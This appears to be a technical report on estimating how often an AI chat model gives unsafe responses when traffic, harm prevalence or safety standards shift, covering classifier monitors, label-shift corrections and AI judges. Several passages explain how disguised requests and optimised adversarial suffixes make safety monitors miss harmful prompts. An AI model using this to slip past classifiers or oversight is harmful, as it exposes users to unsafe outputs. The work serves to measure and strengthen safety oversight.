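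A predictor of whether a language model will answer correctly may be unreliable after a shift. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) finds that predictors trained on labelled queries learn which regions of the old query distribution are easy, and that this doesn't transfer to new distributions. A simpler signal, the average log-probability the model gives to the words it generates, did at least as well as these predictors on familiar queries and substantially better after a shift.

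Average thresholded confidence, the estimator of Garg and colleagues, also uses a model's own confidence. The developer measures a classifier's confidence on the labelled old data, for instance as the probability it gives to its top class, and chooses a cut-off so that the share of inputs below it equals the share the classifier got wrong. The estimated error on new data is the share of new inputs below the same cut-off. For example, suppose a classifier got 5% of the old data wrong and 5% of its confidence scores were below 0.7. If 8% of its scores on the new data are below 0.7, the estimated error is 8%. The inputs below the cut-off don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong, but the method assumes that the two shares still match on the new data. If new inputs make the classifier confidently wrong, its error rises but the estimate doesn't.

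There is evidence that a fixed confidence cut-off often stops working on new datasets. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested a trained confidence score on six datasets not used in its training. The score still ranked answers better than other methods did, but the language model's accuracy was 65%, compared with 81% on familiar datasets, so a smaller share of the answers above a given cut-off were correct.

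*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies safety classifiers that work from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Small changes to the embeddings, meant to imitate a model update, left average confidence at around 70–75% while balanced accuracy fell to 50–55%, little better than guessing. The experiment altered the embeddings rather than the requests, so it didn't test covariate shift in what users ask, but it shows that a classifier's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply.

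Confidence is also harder to interpret for a chat model than for a classifier. A chat model can be confident that instructions are correct even when giving them is unsafe. Average thresholded confidence therefore suits a classifier that screens requests or grades responses better than it suits the chat model itself.

### Can a monitor detect the shift and correct for it?

For free text, developers usually estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish old requests from new ones. If the classifier gives a request probability q of being new, the request's weight is q / (1 − q), multiplied by the ratio of old to new sample sizes. Old requests that resemble the new traffic get large weights, and old requests unlike it get weights near zero.

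*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this method on safety classifiers, along with a monitor meant to detect the shift. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one.

The study covered two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each gives a prompt a score for how likely it is to be unsafe. Leong tested them on five kinds of shifted prompt:

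- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- versions in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
- harmful passages placed inside long benign texts
- jailbreaks from public collections, which Leong calls "temporal" shift, although the data are not sorted by date
- harmful prompts with a suffix that a program had optimised to fool a classifier.

With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, the experiment had 800 runs, down from 3,600 in the pre-registered plan. In each run, the classifier received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

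The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. It eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures were all early or false alarms. With the smaller window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the shift on average.

These results depend on the harmless traffic being fairly uniform. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Leong ran this test only on DeBERTa.

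An alarm also shows only that the scores have changed, not whether the classifier's accuracy has. In a separate test, Leong used 22 prompts whose suffixes had caused DeBERTa to rate harmful content as safe. DeBERTa's monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs because the classifier wrongly gave most of the prompts the same low scores as harmless ones. The sample is small, and the test software cut the suffix off four of the prompts, but developers should expect the same problem with any attack that makes harmful prompts score as safe.

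### Why the estimated weights collapsed

After an alarm, Leong's system reweights 300 old labelled examples and uses them to recalculate the classifier's prediction sets. The target coverage, meaning the share of sets that contain the correct label, is 90%. The system limits the weights to between 0.1 and 10 to keep any example from dominating.

For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the second classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every old example received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, reweighting had essentially no effect. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the correction recovered only 1.5 points. For DeBERTa, whose weights did not all fall to the minimum, the correction raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

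The effective sample size was misleading for the three classifiers that collapsed. It was about 300 out of 300, which normally suggests that the correction reduced precision very little, but here it was that high because there was no correction.

Part of the explanation is that each embedding contains 768 to 4,096 numbers. When there are more numbers than examples, a simple classifier can find a combination that separates almost any two samples. Leong showed this by randomly splitting unshifted Text-Moderation data into "old" and "new" groups. The second classifier separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the data used to train it, but did no better than chance on held-out data. Even without a shift, 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. Embedding length can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeBERTa's embeddings are just as long as Text-Moderation's.

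Leong partly fixed the problem with principal component analysis, which reduces the embeddings to the directions in which they vary most. With 32 dimensions, coverage on the "temporal" jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both collapsed again. Leong measured this recovery only for this kind of shift, and Llama Guard's effective sample size was only about 20, so its corrected threshold was based on very little data.

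A more basic problem with treating these results as a test of covariate shift is that the share of harmful prompts changed along with the wording. Leong points out that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful, while the reference prompts were harmless. In the reweighting tests, every old example was labelled harmless and every new one harmful, so reweighting the old examples could not show how a classifier performs on harmful ones.

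Coverage could still rise because the reweighting loosened the threshold and let more labels into each prediction set. A set that includes both "harmful" and "harmless" always contains the right label but is useless, and Leong did not measure how large the sets became. The collapse of the weights is a more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on how anyone labelled the prompts. We can infer little from the recovery figures about whether importance weighting would work under covariate shift alone.

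*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of transferring a confidence threshold between ordinary question-answering datasets, including reweighting with estimated density ratios. In one transfer between multiple-choice tests, it concludes that old data help but that labelled examples from the new dataset are necessary. In a transfer between two sets of open-ended questions, no strategy could certify any answers, even with new labels.

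### What a summary of the text leaves out

Compressing the embeddings makes the weights easier to estimate, but it can undermine the assumption that justifies using them. Tasche proves that covariate shift carries over to a summary, for every new mix that overlaps with the old one, only if the summary is *sufficient*, meaning it keeps everything in the input that affects the probability of the label. Principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, which may be the topic or the writing style. Leong's 32 dimensions retained 82–91% of the variance, but we can't tell from this whether they retained what matters for safety.

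The disguised prompts in the running example can have the same problem as the questions about doses and household chemicals. Suppose that half of the 100 disguised prompts were fiction, with a failure rate of 5%, and half were professional enquiries, with a failure rate of 15%. Together they have the original failure rate of 10%. If all the growth in disguised requests comes from professional enquiries, the new conditional unsafe rate is 6.1%. If it all comes from fiction, the rate is 3.1%. A developer who treats "disguised" as one category gets 4.6% either way. The safety claim is false if the growth comes from professional enquiries, because the overall rate is then about 71 per 100,000, but true if it comes from fiction, which gives a rate of about 41.

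Lin and colleagues call this omitted variable bias. If the verdict depends only on the content of the request and response, hidden facts about the user do not bias an estimate based on the full text, because neither the model nor the grader has access to them. An estimate based on the summary can still be biased by details the summary leaves out.

Written out, their bound on the error is

largest error = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

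Here σ is the typical size of the predictor's errors on the old data, and ν² is the average squared weight. In the worked correction, ν² is 2, so the 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of 1,000/2 = 500. C_Y measures how much of the predictor's error the omitted variable would explain, C_D measures how much it would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely these two effects are related.

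For the fiction and professional enquiries, σ is about 0.134, ν is 1.41, C_Y is 0.12, C_D is 0.67 and ρ is 1. Their product is 1.5 percentage points, which equals the difference between 4.6% and either true rate. But a developer who didn't know about the two subgroups would have to guess the last three values. Lin and colleagues suggest gauging their size by hiding some known features and measuring the effect.

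They also tested the problem on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using MATH, a collection of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training. The new data were two sets of altered problems, one with superficial changes such as different numbers and one with changes to the underlying logic. The doubly robust estimate overstated the model's performance on both sets, and by more when the logic had changed.

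Lin and colleagues compared the original problems with versions whose logic had been altered. When they estimated the weights with simpler language models, the average squared weight was close to 1 for most of those models, which would normally suggest that the mix had barely changed. GPT-4.1's own representation showed a much larger difference. Weights near 1 can therefore mean either that the traffic is the same or that the representation used to estimate them leaves out what changed.

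The strength of omitted variables also differs between datasets, so a developer can't simply use a value from another study. Lin and colleagues used the product ρ × C_Y × C_D as a setting when training models to withstand such shifts. The best setting was about 0.8 for a dataset on the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for one on hate speech. In the example of fiction and professional enquiries, the product is only 0.08, yet the overall unsafe rate could be 41 or 71.

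## If the share of harmful requests changes, which safety figures still hold?

Under label shift, only the share of harmful requests changes, so a safety figure that covers only harmful requests, or only benign ones, still holds. A figure that combines the two no longer holds, but the developer can often correct it without new labels, and doesn't have to work out how thousands of kinds of request have changed in frequency.

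Write π for the harmful share, c for the conditional unsafe rate and b for the unsafe rate on benign requests. Then

c = Σ over x of P(x|harmful) × u(x)

U = π × c + (1 − π) × b.

Label shift leaves P(x|harmful) and u(x) unchanged, so c and b stay the same whatever share of requests is harmful. U also depends on π, so it rose from 29 to 67 per 100,000 when π tripled in the running example.

Daily counts also depend on traffic volume. A service with 10 million requests a day would produce about 2,900 unsafe responses daily before the shift and 6,700 after it. If traffic also doubled, the count would be about 13,300, with the conditional rate still at 1.9%.

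### A filter's precision depends on how common harm is

Suppose the developer also runs a classifier that flags suspected harmful requests for human review but doesn't affect the model's responses. It catches 95% of plain harmful requests and 50% of disguised ones. With nine plain harmful requests for every disguised one, its true positive rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. Its false positive rate, the share of benign requests it flags, is 1%.

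Label shift leaves both of these rates unchanged but changes the classifier's precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. The table gives the numbers per 100,000 requests.

| Harmful share | Harmful, flagged | Benign, flagged | Precision | Unsafe responses | Conditional unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5 | 999 | 8% | 11.9 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 905 | 990 | 48% | 28.9 | 1.9% |
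| 3% | 2,715 | 970 | 74% | 66.7 | 1.9% |

When harmful requests are 0.1% of traffic, eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. The classifier is no worse than it was when harmful requests were 1% of traffic. It still flags nearly all harmful requests and 1% of benign ones, but benign requests are now so common that 1% of them is far more than the total number of harmful requests.

Precision rises with the share of harmful requests. If that share grew from 1% to 3%, a team that judged its filter by precision would see an improvement from 48% to 74%, even though unsafe responses would more than double and the filter would miss 285 harmful requests per 100,000 requests instead of 95. A claim about how rarely unflagged requests are harmful would also fail, because the rate would go from fewer than one in 1,000 to almost three in 1,000.

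Accuracy hardly changes. The classifier is right on 98.9% of requests when 1% are harmful and on 98.7% when 3% are, because accuracy mostly reflects performance on benign requests. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate when 1% of requests are harmful.

### Recovering the harmful share from the flag rate

The developer can't observe π in deployment traffic, but can observe the flag rate, F. Flags come from harmful requests that the classifier catches and benign ones that it flags by mistake:

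F = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Solving for π gives

π = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If harmful requests have risen to 3% of traffic, the classifier flags 3.685% of requests. The estimate is (3.685 − 1) / (90.5 − 1) = 3%, which matches the true share. The developer can put this estimate into the formula for U and get 67 unsafe responses per 100,000, without labelling any of the new traffic.

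Several fields have their own name for this correction. Researchers in quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is, call it adjusted classify and count. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test, though they had used a similar estimator as early as 1966. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended it to any number of classes, proved bounds on its error and named it black box shift estimation.

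The "black box" is the classifier, since the method uses only its outputs. Lipton and colleagues start from the fact that a classifier's output depends on the true class only through the input. If harmful requests look the same as before, the classifier must flag the same share of them. The developer therefore records how often each output occurred together with each class at assessment, in a table called a confusion matrix, and looks for weights that make the old table match the new outputs. With two classes, and all shares in per cent of traffic, the equations are

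0.905 × w_harmful + 0.99 × w_benign = 3.685 (flagged)

0.095 × w_harmful + 98.01 × w_benign = 96.315 (not flagged).

The solution is 3 for harmful requests and about 0.98 for benign ones. Multiplying the counts in the original table by these values changes the 19 unsafe responses to harmful requests to 57 and the 9.9 unsafe responses to benign requests to 9.7. The total is again 67.

This is importance weighting with one weight per class instead of one per request. It avoids the weight collapse that Leong found, because the number of weights to estimate doesn't grow with the length of the embeddings.

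The method works only if label shift holds, every class in the new traffic appeared in the assessment data, and the classifier's outputs distinguish the classes. If the classifier flagged harmful and benign requests equally often, TPR − FPR would be zero and the equations would have no unique solution. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, though. One that caught only 60% of harmful requests and flagged 20% of benign ones would still give the right answer on average, but the correction would divide every sampling error by 0.4 instead of 0.895, making it larger.

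When harm is rare, even a good classifier needs many labelled requests from the assessment. Suppose the developer estimated a false positive rate of 1% from 1,000 labelled benign requests. The 95% interval is about 0.6 percentage points either way, so if the estimated harmful share is also 1%, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.7%. Narrowing the range for the harmful share to 0.1 points either way would take about 47,000 labelled benign requests. Logging more traffic wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate and not the flag rate.

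### Estimating the share from scores instead of flags

A flag discards information, because a request that the classifier rates 51% likely to be harmful counts the same as one it rates 99% likely. Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that uses the probabilities themselves. It is an application of expectation-maximisation, a general technique for estimating a quantity when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. The steps are:

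1. Begin with the old harmful share as the current estimate, π.
2. For each new request, take the classifier's probability p that it is harmful and adjust it for the current estimate. The adjusted probability is p × π/π_old, divided by the sum of that number and (1 − p) × (1 − π)/(1 − π_old).
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over the new traffic. This average is the new estimate of π.
4. Repeat the adjustment and the averaging until the estimate stops changing.

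In the running example, suppose the classifier gives only two scores, and its probabilities of harm are the shares found at assessment, 48% for flagged requests and 0.1% for unflagged ones. The new traffic has a flag rate of 3.685%, so averaging the unadjusted probabilities gives a harmful share of 1.85%. This is too low because the probabilities still reflect the lower share of harmful requests at assessment. Adjusting them to a share of 1.85% raises the probability for a flagged request to 63% and the average to 2.5%. Repeating the adjustment gives 2.81%, 2.93% and 2.98%, and the estimate settles at 3%. By then the probability for a flagged request is 74%, the same as the precision in the table above.

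*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why this works. The procedure finds the harmful share that makes the observed scores most likely. The likelihood is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower peak.

However, the scores have to be calibrated, so that 30% of the requests with a score of 30% are harmful. Neural networks usually need an adjustment after training to achieve this. If the classifier in the example gave flagged requests a probability of 60% instead of the correct 48%, the method would settle at 3.4%. With the same error, it would report 1.4% even if the true share were still 1%. The flag-rate correction avoids this problem because it relies on the classifier's measured behaviour on labelled data, not on its probabilities.

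Garg, Wu and colleagues found that, with calibrated scores, the likelihood method had between a half and a tenth of the mean squared error of black box shift estimation on artificial data and two collections of small images. They attribute the difference to the information lost in reducing scores to a confusion matrix. When they gave both methods the same coarse information, the results were similar. A safety team would therefore choose between them mainly on precision. Both methods depend on label shift and fail when it doesn't hold. González and colleagues examined this weakness by testing such methods on several kinds of shift.

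### When harmful requests change form

Under covariate shift in the running example, harmful requests remain 1% of traffic, but the share of them that are disguised rises from 10% to 40%. The classifier then catches only 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of harmful requests, and its flag rate falls from 1.895% to 1.76%.

The developer, who still believes that the true positive rate is 90.5%, calculates the share of harmful requests as (1.76 − 1) / 89.5 = 0.85%, so they seem to have become less common. With the old conditional rate of 1.9%, the overall unsafe rate appears to have fallen from 29 to 26 per 100,000, but it has risen to 56.

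Most of the error comes from the conditional rate, which is now 4.6%. The flag-rate correction can't detect this because it only estimates how many requests are harmful. The method of Saerens and colleagues would also give 0.85% from these flags.

The flag rate can stay the same even when the share of harmful requests rises. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, and with a classifier that distinguishes the classes, the shares of its outputs stay the same if and only if the class shares do. This guarantee no longer applies if the harmful requests themselves also change. Suppose the harmful share rises from 1% to 1.18% and 40% of harmful requests are now disguised. The extra requests make up for the ones that the classifier now misses, so the flag rate is still 1.895%. The estimated harmful share therefore stays at 1% and the estimated unsafe rate at 29 per 100,000, while the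 true unsafe rate is 64 per 100,000.

One possible remedy is to treat plain and disguised harmful requests as separate classes. A rise in disguised requests then changes only the class shares, so label shift can hold for the three classes even though it failed for two. The developer would need a classifier with at least three outputs, because the shares of flagged and unflagged requests aren't enough to determine the shares of three classes.

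It would also be hard to estimate the disguised share precisely. Disguised requests were 0.1% of all traffic at assessment. If a special detector caught 60% of them and flagged 0.5% of everything else, a rise in its false positive rate to 0.6% would increase the estimated disguised share by about 0.17 percentage points, which is more than the original share. People who want to avoid detection can also always invent a disguise that isn't among the developer's classes.

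### When benign requests change

Harmless users can also make the correction go wrong. Suppose a university course on computer security leads many students to ask the model innocent questions that resemble requests for hacking help. The classifier now flags 1.5% of benign requests instead of 1%. Harmful requests are still 1% of traffic, and the classifier still catches 90.5% of them, so the flag rate is 0.905% + 1.485% = 2.39%. The correction gives (2.39 − 1) / 89.5, or about 1.55%, so the share of harmful requests seems to have increased by more than half.

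The error is about 0.55 percentage points whether harmful requests are common or rare, so it matters most when they are rare. If the true share were 0.1%, the estimate would be 0.66%, more than six times the true value. In the running example, a false positive rate of 2% would raise the estimated overall unsafe rate to about 50 per 100,000, which is the limit in the safety claim, so the developer might withdraw a claim that was still true.

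If the classifier makes fewer false alarms than before, the formula underestimates the harmful share. With a false positive rate of 0.5% and a true harmful share of 0.1%, it gives an estimate of about −0.5%. In a large sample, a negative estimate shows that the old error rates no longer apply, so teams that automatically replace negative estimates with zero lose a useful warning.

### Correcting AI judges

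Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's responses, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Because the judge makes mistakes, its pass rate differs from the share of responses that people would pass. The same formula corrects for this, with the judge's pass rate in place of the flag rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge accepts 60% of its answers, and the correction recovers the true accuracy of (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50%. Without the correction, the judge's acceptance rate overstates a model's accuracy when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%.

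People have to label a sample of answers to measure the judge's error rates. This sample may have a different share of correct answers from the test data, for example because the developer chose it to study the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. This condition is the label shift assumption applied to verdicts.

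Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, lacks this property. It takes the judge's average score on the test data and adds the average difference between human and judge scores in the labelled sample. If only 25% of the answers in the labelled sample are correct, the judge from the example accepts 45% of the sample, so the difference is −20 points. For a model that is right half the time, the judge accepts 60% of the answers, and prediction-powered inference lowers this to 40%, which is 10 points below the true accuracy.

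Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They labelled a random 10% of each dataset, or roughly 40 to 50 votes. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost useless. They were so wide because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is small when the judge is poor, as the judges were here, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

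Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, and they leave label shift to future work. A developer can make that assumption true by labelling a random sample of current traffic. Prediction-powered inference then works under any kind of shift, but it requires those new labels.

Correcting for a judge's errors is much harder at the low failure rates given in most safety claims. In the running example, 29 of every 100,000 responses are unsafe. A judge that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses would raise about 26 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If the judge's false positive rate were actually 1.05% but the correction assumed 1%, the corrected estimate would rise by about 56 per 100,000, which is more than the limit in the safety claim.

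In such cases it may be better to have people label a random sample and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad responses and failures are rare, their condition implies that the judge has to be wrong less often than the model fails. With a failure rate of 0.05%, it would have to be right about 99.95% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on the chatbot comparisons, where the outcomes are much more evenly balanced.

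### Reusing a judge's error rates for another model

Reusing a judge's measured error rates on new models saves labels, but it assumes that the judge is equally good at grading every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the corrected estimate can be badly wrong when this assumption fails. The correction divides any error in the assumed false positive rate by Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If J is 0.1, an error of 2 percentage points in the false positive rate can move the corrected estimate by nearly 20 points.

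Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 when it graded Qwen but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

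Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

The biology case is extreme, and anyone who measured J for both models would have seen the problem. But on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. A developer who updates a model and reuses the old judge's error rates therefore takes a real risk, even if the traffic and the safety standard stay the same. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing error rates between them, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

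### A quality check that flagged nothing

The correction works only if the automatic check flags something. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic quality check passed all 100 generated test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. These were ordinary product faults, such as mishandled order confirmations, though the wider study also found safety problems involving allergies.

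When a check flags nothing, the numerator of the correction is 0 − FPR, so the estimated defect rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check with no flags can't put any limit on the true rate. This is right for their system, where the check seems to have caught none of the defects that mattered, so the denominator, TPR − FPR, was about zero and the correction couldn't give an estimate. But it is too strong as a general rule. If a developer knew from labelled data that a check caught 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would still suggest that no more than about 18% were defective.

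This happened partly because the check that decided whether a conversation passed ignored the AI judge's notes and scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge did read the conversations, and in a larger set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much AI judges notice, but good evidence that a failure rate of zero on a dashboard may mean very little. A single analyst identified the 23 defects. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the defect rate in real orders was probably lower.

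### How common are sensitive conversations in real traffic?

All of these corrections are sensitive to how rare the harmful class is, and developers publish few figures on that. The best-known are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many people have certain kinds of sensitive conversation with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that about 0.07% of weekly active users showed signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 0.15% of emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI cautioned that these estimates were rough and that some users fall into more than one category.

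Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal plans usually needs help, and the danger is that the model will respond badly. Although these conversations are not harmful requests in the sense used so far, the same base-rate arithmetic applies, because the overall rate of bad responses depends on how common such conversations are.

The figures are also shares of users, but a safety claim usually depends on the share of requests. Suppose the average user sends 50 messages a week. If each person with signs of suicidal intent sends 5 messages that show it, then 0.15% of users corresponds to 0.015% of messages. If each sends 50 such messages, the same share of users corresponds to 0.15% of messages. A developer who puts the share of users into the formula for U could be wrong by a factor of ten.

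At these levels, false positives could easily distort the estimates. If the true share were 0.15%, a classifier that catches 90% of the relevant users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 0.23% of users, and over 40% of those flags would be mistakes. To correct for this, the developer would need to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

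The estimated number of people has grown, even though there is no newer estimate of the share. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% was 1.2 million people. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million. The extra 150,000 people come entirely from the growth in users, so the calculation can't show whether the share has changed.

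*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. If that reduction applies to a fixed mix of sensitive conversations, it would still hold under label shift. But the number of bad responses might not fall, because a 65% reduction would be cancelled out if such conversations became about 2.9 times as common.

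The tests behind figures like these may not match real conversations. The mental health tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* consist of deliberately hard cases, as do the company's harassment tests of GPT-5.5. Label shift alone would not change the failure rate on real sensitive conversations, but these tests don't estimate that rate because their cases are unusually hard.

More recently, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The remaining 1% is a share of simulated responses, not of people, so taking 1% of NPR's 1.35 million people doesn't show that 13,500 people a week receive a response that breaks policy. Someone who receives 100 responses, each with an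 independent 1% chance of breaking policy, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one that does.

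## What happens when the standard for a safe response changes?

The corrections for covariate and label shift reuse old verdicts and change how much each one counts. They assume that a response that was safe at assessment is still safe today. Under concept shift, this assumption fails for some responses, and reweighting can't correct verdicts that are now wrong.

In the running example, new medical guidance raises the overall unsafe rate from 29 to 79 per 100,000, even though users ask the same questions and the model gives the same answers. A standard can also change because a developer rewrites its policy or a legislature passes a law. Whether a response is safe sometimes depends on who is asking or where they are, and a text log may not include this information.

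### A developer revises its policy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave and gives examples of compliant and violating responses. In the version of 11 April 2025, the section "Do not encourage self-harm" contains a short rule and one example, in which a user asks directly about methods of suicide.

By 27 October, the section in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had become "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". The model should now respond supportively whenever the context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life, even if the user doesn't mention suicide. In one new example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. An answer that expresses sympathy and then suggests hardware stores is a violation. In another, a user who hasn't slept for two nights and feels close to "universal truths" asks for the cheapest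 flights to Iceland tomorrow, and listing them is also a violation.

A grader using only the April section would have had no reason to fail the list of flights. A strict grader might have found grounds elsewhere in the April document, such as the instruction to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. OpenAI describes the revision as making "some of our longstanding goals more explicit". If its graders were already applying those goals, the new text changed few verdicts. Comparing two versions of a policy therefore shows where verdicts may have changed, but not how many did.

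Some edits to a safety standard don't change which responses count as safe. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log of updates, record that in September 2025 the company renamed its highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root". This changed the label on nearly every section on safety, but the renaming alone doesn't make any response safer or less safe.

Models can do badly on a standard that their developer has only just started testing. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results under new grading guides ("taxonomies"). The previous version of GPT-5 complied with them in 27% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and in 50% of those about emotional reliance on the chatbot. The same model scored 77% on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for longer. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the standards being new,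 because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and some sets may have been harder than others.

### A law changes

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 adds two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes one as concerning systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material.

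A chat model that creates or edits images could be lawful on 1 December and prohibited on 2 December without any change in its behaviour or log.

However, the ban applies to placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them, so it doesn't directly determine whether an individual response is a violation. Lewis Silkin explains that it applies to providers only if such material is the system's intended purpose or, in some circumstances, a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. One prohibited image therefore doesn't necessarily show that the provider broke the law. A developer who wants to claim that few responses violate the ban first has to define what would make a single response a violation.

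The verdict can also depend on facts outside the log. Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and a grader can't determine this from a photograph and an instruction to edit it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. To check this, a grader would need the original image as well as the edited one.

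Whether the new EU ban changes a safety figure depends on which standard the safety claim uses. OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* already mentions a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. The ban may therefore change few verdicts on whether responses comply with OpenAI's policy, but more on whether they comply with EU law.

### The facts change

Both 2025 versions of the *Model Spec* instruct the model to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were improper. Whether advice is improper depends on facts about medicine, chemistry or engineering, so the correct verdict can change while the policy stays the same. In the running example, doctors discover that the usual dose of a medicine is dangerous, so an answer recommending that dose becomes unsafe under the existing rule.

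One newly prioritised hazard is emotional reliance, where someone becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025, OpenAI announced it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. A warm reply that encouraged a lonely user to depend on the model might have passed a test only for encouragement of self-harm.

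In this case, the facts changed and OpenAI revised its policy at the same time. Whether an old safety figure became wrong or had always been wrong depends on what it claimed. If a dose was always dangerous, a claim that few answers were harmful was false from the start, and the new guidance only revealed the error. But a claim that few answers contradicted current medical guidance was true when the developer made it and became false when the guidance changed.

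### The same words come from someone else

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with them. Once such a rule exists, the unsafe rate can rise without further policy changes because more teenagers use the model.

Suppose all users were adults at the time of the assessment, and 1% of requests were for violent roleplay that the policy allowed for adults. If 5% of those requests now come from teenagers and the model still complies, 50 responses per 100,000 become unsafe. The overall rate of unsafe responses rises from 29 to 79 per 100,000, as it did with the medical guidance.

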